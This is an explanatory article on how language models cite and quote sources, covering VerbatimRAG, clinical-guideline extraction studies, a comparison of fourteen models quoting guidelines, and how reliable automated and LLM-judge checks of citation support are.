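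Anthropic's evidence for the quality of its citations is thin. The company reports that recall in its internal tests was up to 15% better than with most systems that developers had built themselves, but the announcement doesn't describe the tests. Endex, a customer that makes an AI agent for financial firms, reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. Such a drop is expected when software writes the quotations and pointers, but it doesn't show how often the cited sentences supported the agent's claims.

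### VerbatimRAG: answers made of source text

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, doesn't let a model write any of the answer's content. It retrieves passages, selects the parts relevant to the question and quotes them to the reader. The answer makes no claims beyond the quotations, so it can't overstate its source as Claude's prose can. The selection can still go wrong, and Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, tested how well different models select the relevant text.

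Some of the models they tested were ordinary language models, which receive a question and a passage and write out the relevant spans. Those spans still have to be checked for exactness, as LangExtract's search does. The alternative is a small model that can't generate text. It reads the question and passage together and gives each token a probability of being evidence. Software marks the tokens above a threshold (0.2 in the best version), drops spans shorter than 10 characters, joins spans no more than 20 characters apart, and copies the remaining spans from the passage. The model has 150 million parameters, and Recski and colleagues trained it on about 21,000 pairs of queries and passages labeled by a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B.

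The passages came from the ACL Anthology, a library of about 120,000 papers on language technology. A model generated search queries from sections of these papers, and the system retrieved five passages for each query. For 20 queries and their 100 passages, the researchers marked by hand the text that answered the query. They judged 47 passages relevant, marked 78 spans in them, and found nothing to extract in the other 53.

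The main score is word-level F1. Precision $P$ is the share of the words selected by a model that the annotators had also marked, recall $R$ is the share of the marked words that the model selected, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1 is high only when both are high. A model that selects every word of every passage would have perfect recall but poor precision.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
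|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, asked for whole paragraphs | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, asked for whole paragraphs | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

The annotators hadn't marked about a third of the words the best model selected, and the model missed more than half of the words they had marked. All the words it selected would have passed a check for exact quotation.

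The small model outscored the much larger one that had labeled its training data, probably because about half the passages in that data had nothing to extract. It selected nothing from 60 of the 100 passages. Only 53 were irrelevant, so it must have skipped at least seven relevant ones. Mistral Small, when asked for whole paragraphs, skipped only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant passages. One query asked how many training examples remained after downsampling (discarding part of a dataset to balance it) in work on hate speech. A retrieved passage gave detailed statistics on a hate speech dataset but didn't mention downsampling. The small model correctly selected nothing, but four of the other systems quoted from the passage. A reader could easily mistake an exact figure from a real paper for the answer.

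The results show that a system can copy text perfectly but still choose poorly what to quote. The scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, though, because people also disagree about what to quote. For one query, the annotators cut a 4,700-character passage to one 92-character sentence, but they kept 76% of another passage. Recski and colleagues didn't measure how closely two annotators would agree, so nobody knows what score a careful person would get. The test had only 20 queries, so the small model's five-point lead could disappear on a different set. It also included none of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which might choose better.

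### Line numbers in British clinical guidelines

A poor choice matters more when a doctor acts on the answer. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to answer clinical questions using only the text of British guidelines. Their main set had 96 questions on acute care at University College London Hospital, such as when to give a second dose or when to call intensive care. They added 50 questions on cancer care from an NHS trust in Somerset and 500 model-generated questions on guidelines from NICE, which issues national guidance.

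In every method the model first picks one guideline from a list. The methods then differ:

- **Line numbers:** the model sees the guideline with numbered lines and returns numbers, and software retrieves those lines.
- **Copying:** the model types out the relevant lines.
- **"Safety":** the model types out the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, and labels each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.
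- **"Junior doctor":** the model drafts an answer from memory, then types out the guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft.

Only the first method has software copy the text. In the others, the prompt forbids paraphrase but nothing prevents it.

On the hospital questions, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, line selection recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers, while copying recovered 83%. But line selection's answers averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for copying, and its precision was 54%, compared with 79%. Copying also had the higher F1 score. Ive and colleagues still conclude that line selection gives the best results, because they value completeness above brevity, which is a reasonable priority in a hospital.

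It is less clear that the line numbers caused the improvement. Under the published prompt for line selection, the model must return the "MAXIMUM number" of relevant lines and include any line it is unsure about. The copying prompt calls for the minimum set that fully answers the question, and the "Safety" prompt for the smallest. A model that may return more text will miss less of the relevant text. The hospital's reference answers also consisted of selected guideline lines, which favors a method that returns lines. In Somerset, where clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, line selection recovered 57% of the words and copying 53%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Testing whether numbering helps would require giving both methods the same instruction about length.

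Three clinicians, all members of the research team, also compared line selection with the "Safety" method. They read the answers to the 96 hospital questions alongside the original guidelines and rated their completeness:

| Rating | Line numbers | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
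| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The "Safety" method left out something important in 16 of 96 answers, even though its prompt had a special label for safety-critical sentences. Clinicians rated 85.4% of its answers "very relevant", against 69.8% for the other method. Its answer on treating pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) gave the core drugs but omitted the follow-up with a cardiologist and the stomach-protecting medicine that the guideline prescribes with those drugs. A doctor who read only the answer, without the full guideline, would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

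Line selection produced no major omissions, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one model and 96 questions. The clinicians also rated four of its answers irrelevant, and an irrelevant answer probably omits something important, so the count of zero may be slightly too low. In one minor omission, an answer about when to send home a patient with a kidney stone left out the criterion on the stone's size and position, which is in a separate table. The study covered only text, and guidelines often put thresholds and doses in tables or flowcharts.

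Line selection worked less well on long documents. The NICE guidelines averaged 881 lines, against 73 for the hospital's. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5 mini returned an average of 441 words per answer, compared with 28 in the reference answers, and only 15% of its words matched the reference. Such a long answer may contain everything that matters, but a doctor in a hurry could miss it. The "junior doctor" method gave shorter answers (193 words) and recovered slightly more of the medical terms, apparently because the draft gave the model something specific to look for. But with this method, the model's memory guides the choice of evidence. The prompt asks for corrections as well as support, which should help when the draft is wrong, but the study didn't test wrong drafts separately.

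### How an exact quotation can mislead

Recski and colleagues call their system "hallucination-free". They define hallucinations as output that is "factually inaccurate, irrelevant, or nonsensical". The label is wrong by that definition, because every model they tested selected some text that the annotators considered irrelevant. It is accurate only in the narrower sense that the software doesn't invent words. Ive and colleagues more carefully describe extraction as "hallucination-resistant" in their title.

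Copied sentences can combine to give a meaning that isn't in the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from news articles. Human annotators found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries. In 15.4%, a word such as "he" or "that" no longer clearly referred to anything, and in 3.9% it referred to the wrong thing. In 10.7%, a connection between statements was broken, such as a "but" with nothing before it, and in 1.1% the connection was false. In 4.9%, the selection of sentences gave a misleading impression.

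One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave thousands of pounds of trash behind. A later sentence, beginning "That's why", said an Indian army team planned to collect some of it. A summary kept the sentence about failed climbs and the one beginning "That's why" but dropped the trash in between, so the expedition appeared to be a response to the climbers' failures. Another summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", as though they had died collecting it.

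These were older systems, and a current language model would probably avoid such clumsy joins. The 30% figure shouldn't be applied to VerbatimRAG or to Claude, whose prose can supply the missing connections. But any system that selects spans still removes text from its surroundings, which is what caused the errors. Short units make the problem worse. The hospital guidelines in Ive and colleagues' study averaged about ten words per line, so a lot of the lines must depend on a heading. Suppose a guideline has the heading "Do not give" and the next line is "ibuprofen". If a doctor asks which painkillers to use and the model selects only the second line, the software will return "ibuprofen", copied exactly from the guideline.

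Quoting more of the surrounding text helps by giving the reader more context, but it also adds text that doesn't answer the question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the fewest problems came from taking the first three sentences of each article, which kept neighboring sentences together. Recski and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for whole paragraphs, including the sentences that introduce and interpret the evidence. With this prompt, Mistral Small captured 49% of the marked spans in full, up from 18%, but its precision fell from 40% to 34%.

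Adding context from one document doesn't show what other documents contain. Menick and colleagues give the example of a quotation from a study that several later studies failed to replicate. They suggest having a second model look for quotations against the claim. They also note that some true claims have no short quotation to support them. Supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher", for example, would require a list of every president's occupations.

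These errors are especially hard for automatic checks to detect. Four of the five automatic measures that Zhang and colleagues tried had little or no correlation with the annotators' judgments. An entailment model will almost always approve a copied sentence, as it did with Gao and colleagues' copied search results. A checker has to read the text that the system didn't select to detect a missing warning or a lost heading.

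## Fourteen models quoting clinical guidelines

VerbatimRAG answers only in quotations, but people with clinical questions usually want answers in ordinary sentences. A quotation beside a sentence is useful only if it covers what the sentence claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested how well fourteen language models provide such quotations. They found that most of the models copied guidelines accurately but often quoted too little. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

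### The questions and the prompt

The test used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure (2025), the prevention of cardiovascular disease (2019), diabetes (2026) and cholesterol (2026). The researchers chose 74 subsections and had a language model write three questions from each, 222 in all. One question asks for a fact, one describes a patient and one asks how to discuss the topic with a patient. For example, the model used the subsection on blood pressure categories to write a question about how to classify a 62-year-old man with obesity, diabetes and a reading of 145/90. Two clinicians reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions made with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other suggested rewording five.

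In a separate retrieval step, a model read a short summary of every guideline section and chose up to six that seemed likely to contain the answer. Of eight models compared on this step, seven found the section the question was based on 86% to 93% of the time. The fourteen models in the main test answered from sections the system had already retrieved and couldn't search for more, so differences in search skill don't affect their scores.

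The prompt called for two or three short sentences based only on the supplied sections. After each claim, the model had to add a marker containing the section's identifier and a short verbatim quotation. The answer also had to make sense with all the markers deleted, which prevented models from using the quotations in place of their own statements.

As in LangExtract, the model writes out the quotation and software looks for it in the source. A quotation passes if it matches exactly or differs only in capitals, spacing, dashes, curly quotation marks or the guideline's own reference numbers. A quotation with an ellipsis passes if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the section in the same order. Nearly all of the strong models' quotations matched exactly. Of claude-opus-5's 1,065 quotations, 99.5% were exact and the rest passed with these allowances. All 682 from gemini-3.8-flash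 were exact.

### From claims to fully supported claims

To score an answer, software first splits it into sentences. The model deepseek-v4-flash then discards sentences that make no checkable clinical claim, such as transitions and refusals to answer. The rest count as claims, and software checks whether each one has a quotation and whether the quotation is verbatim.

Finally, deepseek-v4-flash acts as an LLM judge. It is given the question, the claim and the quotation, and decides whether the quotation supports the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicts it. The judge can use the question to work out which patient "she" is, for example, but not as evidence for the claim. If it can't choose between two verdicts, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit. The final verdict is the majority of three attempts. Unlike the entailment model in ALCE, this judge can recognize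 partial support.

Here is how many claims from four of the models survived each filter:

| | gpt-5-mini | gpt-5.4 | claude-opus-5 | claude-haiku-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 568 | 536 | 658 | 345 |
| With a quotation | 568 | 535 | 645 | 258 |
| With a verbatim quotation | 563 | 527 | 645 | 195 |
| At least partially supported | 562 | 527 | 643 | 162 |
| Fully supported | 445 | 405 | 244 | 86 |
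| Fully supported, as a share of all claims | 78.3% | 75.6% | 37.1% | 24.9% |

Zhang and colleagues call the last row the certified claim rate. If a model makes $N$ claims, of which $V$ have a verbatim quotation and $F$ are fully supported, the rate splits into two factors:

$$\frac{F}{N} = \frac{V}{N} \times \frac{F}{V}.$$

For claude-opus-5, the product is 0.980 × 0.378 = 0.371, so nearly all of the loss comes from the second factor. For claude-haiku-4.5, it is 0.565 × 0.441 = 0.249. The smaller model therefore did slightly better than the larger one on claims with a verbatim quotation. Its total is lower because it often ended with an uncited recap and 31% of its quotations failed the verbatim check. It also put quoted evidence in its answers, against instructions, and the filter discarded many of its sentences because they contained little besides the quotations. Only 345 of its 792 sentences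 counted as claims.

The ranking doesn't follow size or price. The small gpt-5-mini came first, gemini-3.8-flash scored 73.5%, and two large models, glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, scored 36.3% and 33.1%. gpt-4.1-mini came last with 13.2%, partly because it tends to put its citations at the end of an answer, and the main analysis matches a quotation to a claim only if the quotation comes soon after it. Under the most lenient setting, the share of gpt-4.1-mini's claims with a citation rises from 49.6% to 86.3%.

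In a different task, models were also better at copying text exactly than at choosing text that supported their answers. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) had three models classify 200 cancer trials by the disease stage of the patients they admitted and quote the abstract as evidence. The models gave an exact quotation in 83% to 91% of runs, but among the classifications that came with evidence, LLM judges accepted that evidence for only 48% to 79%.

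### What the quotations leave out

In one answer, claude-opus-5 advised counseling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The attached quotation covers the counseling, the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention 12 weeks, so the judge marked the claim as partially supported, with an "unsupported addition".

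Zhang and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds. The first row of the table condenses the real aspirin example, and the other three are invented variations on it. The counts are for claims with a verbatim quotation.

| Kind of shortfall | Quotation | Claim | claude-opus-5 | All fourteen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Counsel her about 81 mg of aspirin a day | She should start 81 mg a day at 12 weeks | 347 | 2,725 |
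| Inflated strength | Aspirin may be considered | She should take aspirin | 40 | 293 |
| Inflated scope | Pregnant women with hypertension should take aspirin | Pregnant women should take aspirin | 9 | 115 |
| Association turned into cause | Women who took aspirin had less preeclampsia | Aspirin prevents preeclampsia | 5 | 12 |

Additions make up 87% of the total, and some of them matter. The model glm-5.2 wrote that two statins (cholesterol drugs) are preferred for high-risk patients and gave a dose range for each. The quotation named both drugs but contained no doses. A doctor would most want to check the doses, but could not have used that quotation to spot a wrong one.

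The count for inflated scope is low partly because the judge's instructions required the quotation itself to state the narrower group. The aspirin quotation begins at "should be counseled", so it omits whom the advice is for. On a slide summarizing the recommendation, the American Heart Association applies it to people with hypertension who are planning a pregnancy or become pregnant. If a model had recommended aspirin to every pregnant woman and attached the same quotation, the judge would have had to classify the error as an addition. So the 115 cases don't show that models have mostly stopped the kind of overgeneralizing Peters and Chin-Yee observed.

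The judge found only two contradictions among the 7,049 claims with a verbatim quotation, and the strictest of the three judges tested found eleven. Only 118 claims had no support at all. A reader who glances at one of these quotations will nearly always find it relevant, which probably makes a missing detail harder to notice.

### Searching for the missing evidence

The guideline does mention 12 weeks, in the text that explains the aspirin recommendation. Zhang and colleagues tested how often additions that the cited passage didn't support were supported elsewhere in the sections the answering model had read. For each partially supported claim with such an addition, they gave deepseek-v4-flash the question, the claim and all of those sections. They asked it to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim, or to report that there were none. Software then checked that the copied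 passages were verbatim.

For claude-opus-5, the search succeeded for 316 of 345 claims. Counting these as supported raises its score from 37.1% to 85.1%:

| Outcome for claude-opus-5's claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Fully supported by the attached quotation | 244 |
| Addition, with support found in the sections | 316 |
| Addition, with no support found | 29 |
| Inflated strength or scope, or association turned into cause | 54 |
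| Quotation gives no support | 2 |
| No verbatim quotation | 13 |
| Total | 658 |

The same search raises gpt-5-mini from 78.3% to 92.8%, and its lead over claude-opus-5 shrinks from 41 points to 8. The two models therefore differ mostly in how well they quote the guideline, and much less in how often they go beyond it. With the search, claude-haiku-4.5 still reaches only about 39%, because the search can't help a claim that had no verbatim quotation.

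This is reassuring about the answers but not about the quotations. A doctor who reads the aspirin quotation has to open the guideline to find out whether the model took "12 weeks" from it or made it up, and the quotations are meant to save doctors that step.

A developer could run the same search as a repair step and attach the passages it finds. Adding citations afterwards worked badly when Gao and colleagues tried it, but ChatGPT had written those answers without source documents. Here the models were given the guideline, so there was usually a supporting passage to find. The repair would not fix the 54 overstated claims, which need rewording because they use "should" where the guideline has "may".

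The search also can't show that claude-opus-5 relied on the recovered passage, since the model could have learned about the 12 weeks in training. The 85.1% is somewhat uncertain too. Software confirms that the recovered passages exist, but only deepseek-v4-flash judges whether they support the whole claim, and the researchers' human check covered only the verdicts on the original quotations.

### Long sentences and short quotations

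A sentence is not fully supported if even one of its details is unsupported, so long sentences are less likely to be fully supported. Suppose, for illustration, that a quotation has an 80% chance of covering any given detail and that the details are independent. A sentence with one detail then has an 80% chance of full support, while a sentence with four has a $0.8^4$, or about 41%, chance.

Claude-opus-5 writes long sentences. Just over half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% for gpt-5.4 and 11% for gpt-5-mini. The prompt may have encouraged this, since a model with a lot to include and a limit of three sentences will tend to pack them. But length explains only part of the gap, because claude-opus-5 also did worse on sentences of similar length. The table gives the share of quoted claims with full support, with the number of claims in brackets:

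| Length of claim | claude-opus-5 | gpt-5.4 | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% (108) | 81.0% (195) | 80.9% (340) |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% (202) | 76.4% (178) | 75.2% (161) |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% (335) | 72.1% (154) | 79.0% (62) |

If claude-opus-5 had written the same mix of lengths as gpt-5.4 but kept its own success rate in each row, its overall rate would have been about 45% instead of 38%. The rate for gpt-5.4 was 77%, so by this rough calculation, length accounts for 7 of the 39 points between them. Claude-opus-5 attached an average of 1.6 quotations to each claim, against 1.2 for gpt-5-mini, so it seems to have chosen passages that covered less of what it wrote, rather than too few passages.

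The original prompt probably made this worse by asking for a "SHORT verbatim passage". Zhang and colleagues ran all fourteen models again with that one instruction changed, so that the passage had to support "EVERY point the claim makes". Quotations became 27% longer on average. The certified claim rate rose for thirteen of the models:

| Model | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 78.3% | 88.6% |
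| gpt-5.4 | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 13.2% | 8.3% |

The exception, gpt-4.1-mini, got worse because it attached verbatim quotations to even fewer of its claims.

A gain of 17 points from rewording one line is large, and the stricter wording is clearly the better choice for anyone building such a system. The true gain is probably a little smaller, though. In three runs of the original prompt, claude-opus-5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and the 17 points are measured from the lowest score. Measured from the average of 41.2%, the gain is about 13 points. Even with the stricter prompt, nearly half of claude-opus-5's claims lacked full support from their quotations.

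### Whether people agree with the judge

All these figures depend on the judge's standard for full support, and LLM judges aren't reliable in every setting. To check this judge, two of the paper's authors independently labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. The judge had rated 30 of the pairs as fully supported, 30 as partially supported and 10 as neither.

One annotator agreed with the judge on 64 pairs (91.4%) and the other on 62 (88.6%). The two annotators agreed with each other on 64. Raters can also agree by luck, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

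$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their label proportions but assigned the labels at random. For the first annotator and the judge, $p_o$ is 0.914 and $p_e$ is 0.396, which gives a kappa of 0.858. The second annotator's kappa with the judge was 0.810, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.853. On this sample, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

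Whenever the two annotators disagreed with the judge, they were more lenient. Both accepted every pair that the judge had called fully supported. Of the 30 pairs it had called partial, one annotator rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If the same proportion held for claude-opus-5's 399 partially supported claims, its certified claim rate would be around 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. That is a guess from a small sample drawn from several models, but it suggests that the published figure is somewhat too low.

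Two other judges gave broadly similar results. Deepseek-v4-flash rated 37.8% of claude-opus-5's quoted claims as fully supported, gpt-5-mini rated 38.9%, and grok-4.3, which was stricter with every model, rated 29.6%. With all three judges, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4 scored about twice as high as claude-opus-5, so the ranking of these models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used deepseek-v4-flash for too many tasks. It filtered the claims, judged them and searched for missing evidence, and it was also one of the fourteen models tested. They found no sign that it favored its own answers when judging, but they can't rule out that its filtering affected its own score.

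### What the score leaves out

The questions favored the models, as the researchers acknowledge, because each one came from a guideline subsection that contains the answer. In practice, clinicians ask about patients whom no guideline quite fits, and a model that has to quote something may then do worse. GopherCite had this problem when it answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings.

A claim can also be fully supported by its source and still be wrong. One of the four guidelines is from 2019 and may be out of date. Conversely, the advice to start aspirin at 12 weeks is only partially supported, but it agrees with the guideline.

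The score also doesn't penalize omissions, which clinicians rated separately in Ive and colleagues' study of British guidelines. The easiest way to raise a certified claim rate is therefore to claim less. If claude-opus-5 had left out the 12 weeks, the doctor would have had no start date for the aspirin, but the judge would probably have marked the advice as fully supported.

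## How reliable automated checks of support are

Most published figures on support come from software, and different checkers can give very different results. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI search feature Reddit Answers, researchers ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a model trained to compare claims with documents, marked 28.8% of them as unsupported, while an LLM judge marked 11.0%. Both checkers marked 8.7% of the claims as unsupported, and at least one marked 31.1%. The researchers concluded that these numbers can't establish the true rate of unsupported claims.

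### Five ways to check one claim

*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) includes an example, shortened here, that shows how the main kinds of checker differ. The passage is "The most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island." The claim is "The most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, off the coast of Tasmania." The passage supports only part of the claim because it doesn't give the island's location.

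The simplest check counts shared words. If $C$ is the set of different words in the claim and $P$ the set in the passage, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J = \frac{|C \cap P|}{|C \cup P|}.$$

The claim contains all nine words of the passage and adds four more ("off", "coast", "of" and "Tasmania"), so the overlap is 9/13, or 0.69. "The *least* humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island" contradicts the passage but scores 0.80, because the two share eight of their ten distinct words.

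An embedding check measures the cosine similarity of the two texts, as a retrieval system does. A finer version, BERTScore, gives every word a vector that depends on its context. For each word in the claim, it finds the most similar word in the passage, then averages those similarities. It would probably count "Tasmania" as somewhat similar to "Australia". Both methods give higher scores to texts that share a topic, so they would probably also rate the contradictory claim highly.

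An entailment model has no label for partial support, so it should reject the Tasmania claim just as it would reject an invented claim about the island's airport.

The prompt in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) uses the "according to" test and lets an LLM judge choose between full, partial and no support, and the right answer here is partial support.

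The last method splits a claim into parts, then uses an entailment model or LLM judge to check each one. The Macquarie Island claim has two parts, that the island is the most humid place in Australia and that it lies off the coast of Tasmania. Only one is supported, and the reader can see which one isn't. *WebCiteS* (2024) used this method to evaluate summaries of Chinese search results.

Splitting a claim into parts to check them separately can introduce errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the model leaves a complex claim whole and then accepts it on evidence for only part of it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts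 on the parts are unreliable.

Splitting a claim into parts also can't show what the claim left out. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang (2026) gave LLM judges answers that contained only half of a reference answer. When GPT-4.1 split the answer into parts, it recognized 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. When it split the reference and looked for each part in the answer, it recognized 87%. A developer checking for missing safety warnings would therefore do better to split the source guideline than the model's answer.

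### Whether a checker works on new data

Ding and colleagues compared the scores from eight automatic scorers with human labels and found that no scorer stayed close to the best on every dataset. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

The first four datasets in the table come from AttributionBench, a collection of 1,610 answer sentences with their cited evidence. HAGRID adds 2,150 more, and VitaminC has 4,000 short, edited claims. The table omits a second embedding model and a combination of embeddings and word overlap.

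| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Embeddings (MPNet) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Entailment model (MNLI) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Entailment model (FEVER) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
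| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The MNLI entailment model scored best on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where counting shared words did far better. One likely reason is the length of the evidence, which averages 103 words in AttributedQA and 321 in LFQA. Consistent with this, the model did well on HAGRID, which has long answers but short evidence. But length can't explain all of the differences between datasets. When Ding and colleagues compared only evidence of 89 to 180 words, the model still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA.

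Simple baselines do well on some datasets, but that doesn't mean they can detect support. On VitaminC, where a small edit can decide whether the evidence supports the claim, word overlap and BERTScore reached only about 0.6. These baselines can probably spot a citation to the wrong topic but not a wrong number. Citations to the wrong topic are now rare in at least some settings. In the guideline study by Zhang and colleagues, where the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, nearly all the failures were partial.

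A good average on other datasets is also a poor guide to which scorer to use. When Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three AttributionBench datasets and used it on the fourth, it scored an average of 0.172 below the best scorer for that dataset. Using MiniCheck every time reduced that gap to 0.044. MiniCheck is therefore a reasonable default, but the researchers still recommend that developers label a sample of their own data by hand.

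Ding and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on the AttributionBench datasets. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92, always above chance. On ExpertQA, where no automatic scorer scored above 0.62, it reached 0.73. But it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. On 160 items, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). This is a problem for studies like *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compared eight LLM judges on 624 claim-source pairs. Six LLM judges had supplied the reference labels for support, so a judge may score well just by making the same mistakes they did.

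### Why partial support is the hard case

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues tested older checkers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines. Human assessors had labeled 6,616 pairs as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. The researchers measured how well each checker separated two labels at a time. The best entailment model, from *TRUE*, had an AUROC of 0.93 for full against no support, 0.82 for full against partial, and 0.74 for partial against none. BERTScore did about as well on the first comparison (0.92), worse on the second (0.76) and better on the third (0.79).

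Those differences make sense given how the two methods work. An entailment model should reject partly supported claims along with unsupported ones. For example, the entailment model gave the statement "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership" a score of 0.0004 out of 1 when the source supported only the part about growth. BERTScore rewards similar wording, and a partly supported claim usually resembles its source.

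LLM judges can express partial support, but they often disagree with people about when it applies. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and human assessors labeled the same 6,742 pairs from an evaluation of 45 RAG systems:

| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |

GPT-4o and the human assessors chose the same label for 56% of the pairs of sentences and cited passages, although about 34% would match by chance given how often each used each label. GPT-4o labeled about half as many sentences unsupported as the assessors did. On another set of pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them notice evidence, or it may have swayed them.

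The human labels weren't always better. One answer said that Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source saying that "now she's way less naive". The human assessor marked this as no support. GPT-4o marked it as partial support, which seems right. When another person rejudged 537 pairs, they agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both values are low, so part of the difficulty is the task itself, since careful readers can differ on whether "more discerning" adds a detail or just restates "less naive".

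More recent studies also found that models and people often disagree, though not always in the same direction. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same claims in research reports. The experts and the model agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and the model was usually more lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was stricter than one of the annotators, flagging 12 claims that this annotator had accepted out of 102. The judge in the guideline study was also stricter than the annotators, perhaps because it was instructed to give less credit when in doubt. A judge's leniency therefore seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model.

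Deciding whether a claim needs attention is easier than saying what is wrong with it. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that splits legal answers into small claims and checks each one. Two law-trained annotators also questioned about 80% of the claims it flagged, and it flagged 88% of the claims they questioned. But when choosing among four labels, it matched the annotators on only 45.8% of claims. The annotators saw only the claims the tool had extracted, so the 88% doesn't account for any it failed to extract.

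Some judges do much better. Across five classification tasks, Seo and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between GPT-4o mini and the majority vote of three human annotators. Taking a majority vote evens out individual mistakes, and some of the tasks, such as sorting sources by type, are probably easier than judging support.

### CiteEval's objections to yes-or-no entailment

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that even a perfect entailment test would measure citation quality poorly, because it is applied only to the cited passages and not to the others the model could have cited. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script. The citation passes because the script supports the sentence, even though a physics book would be a better source. Conversely, a citation that partly supports a sentence can get the lowest score even when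 it is the best available and would still help a reader.

Another objection is that some sentences shouldn't have a citation. A model may repeat the question, do arithmetic on figures it already gave, or say that it can't find an answer in the documents. A citation recall score like ALCE's counts each of these as a failure if it has no citation. Annotators attributed 87.0% of the statements in Xu and colleagues' benchmark to the retrieved passages, so up to 13% could be scored unfairly.

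Xu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a rating from 1 to 5. Before rating, annotators marked which citations to delete as misleading, redundant or substandard, and which to add to supply missing evidence or improve credibility. An automatic version, which uses GPT-4o to suggest the same kinds of edits, had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.41 for the entailment model.

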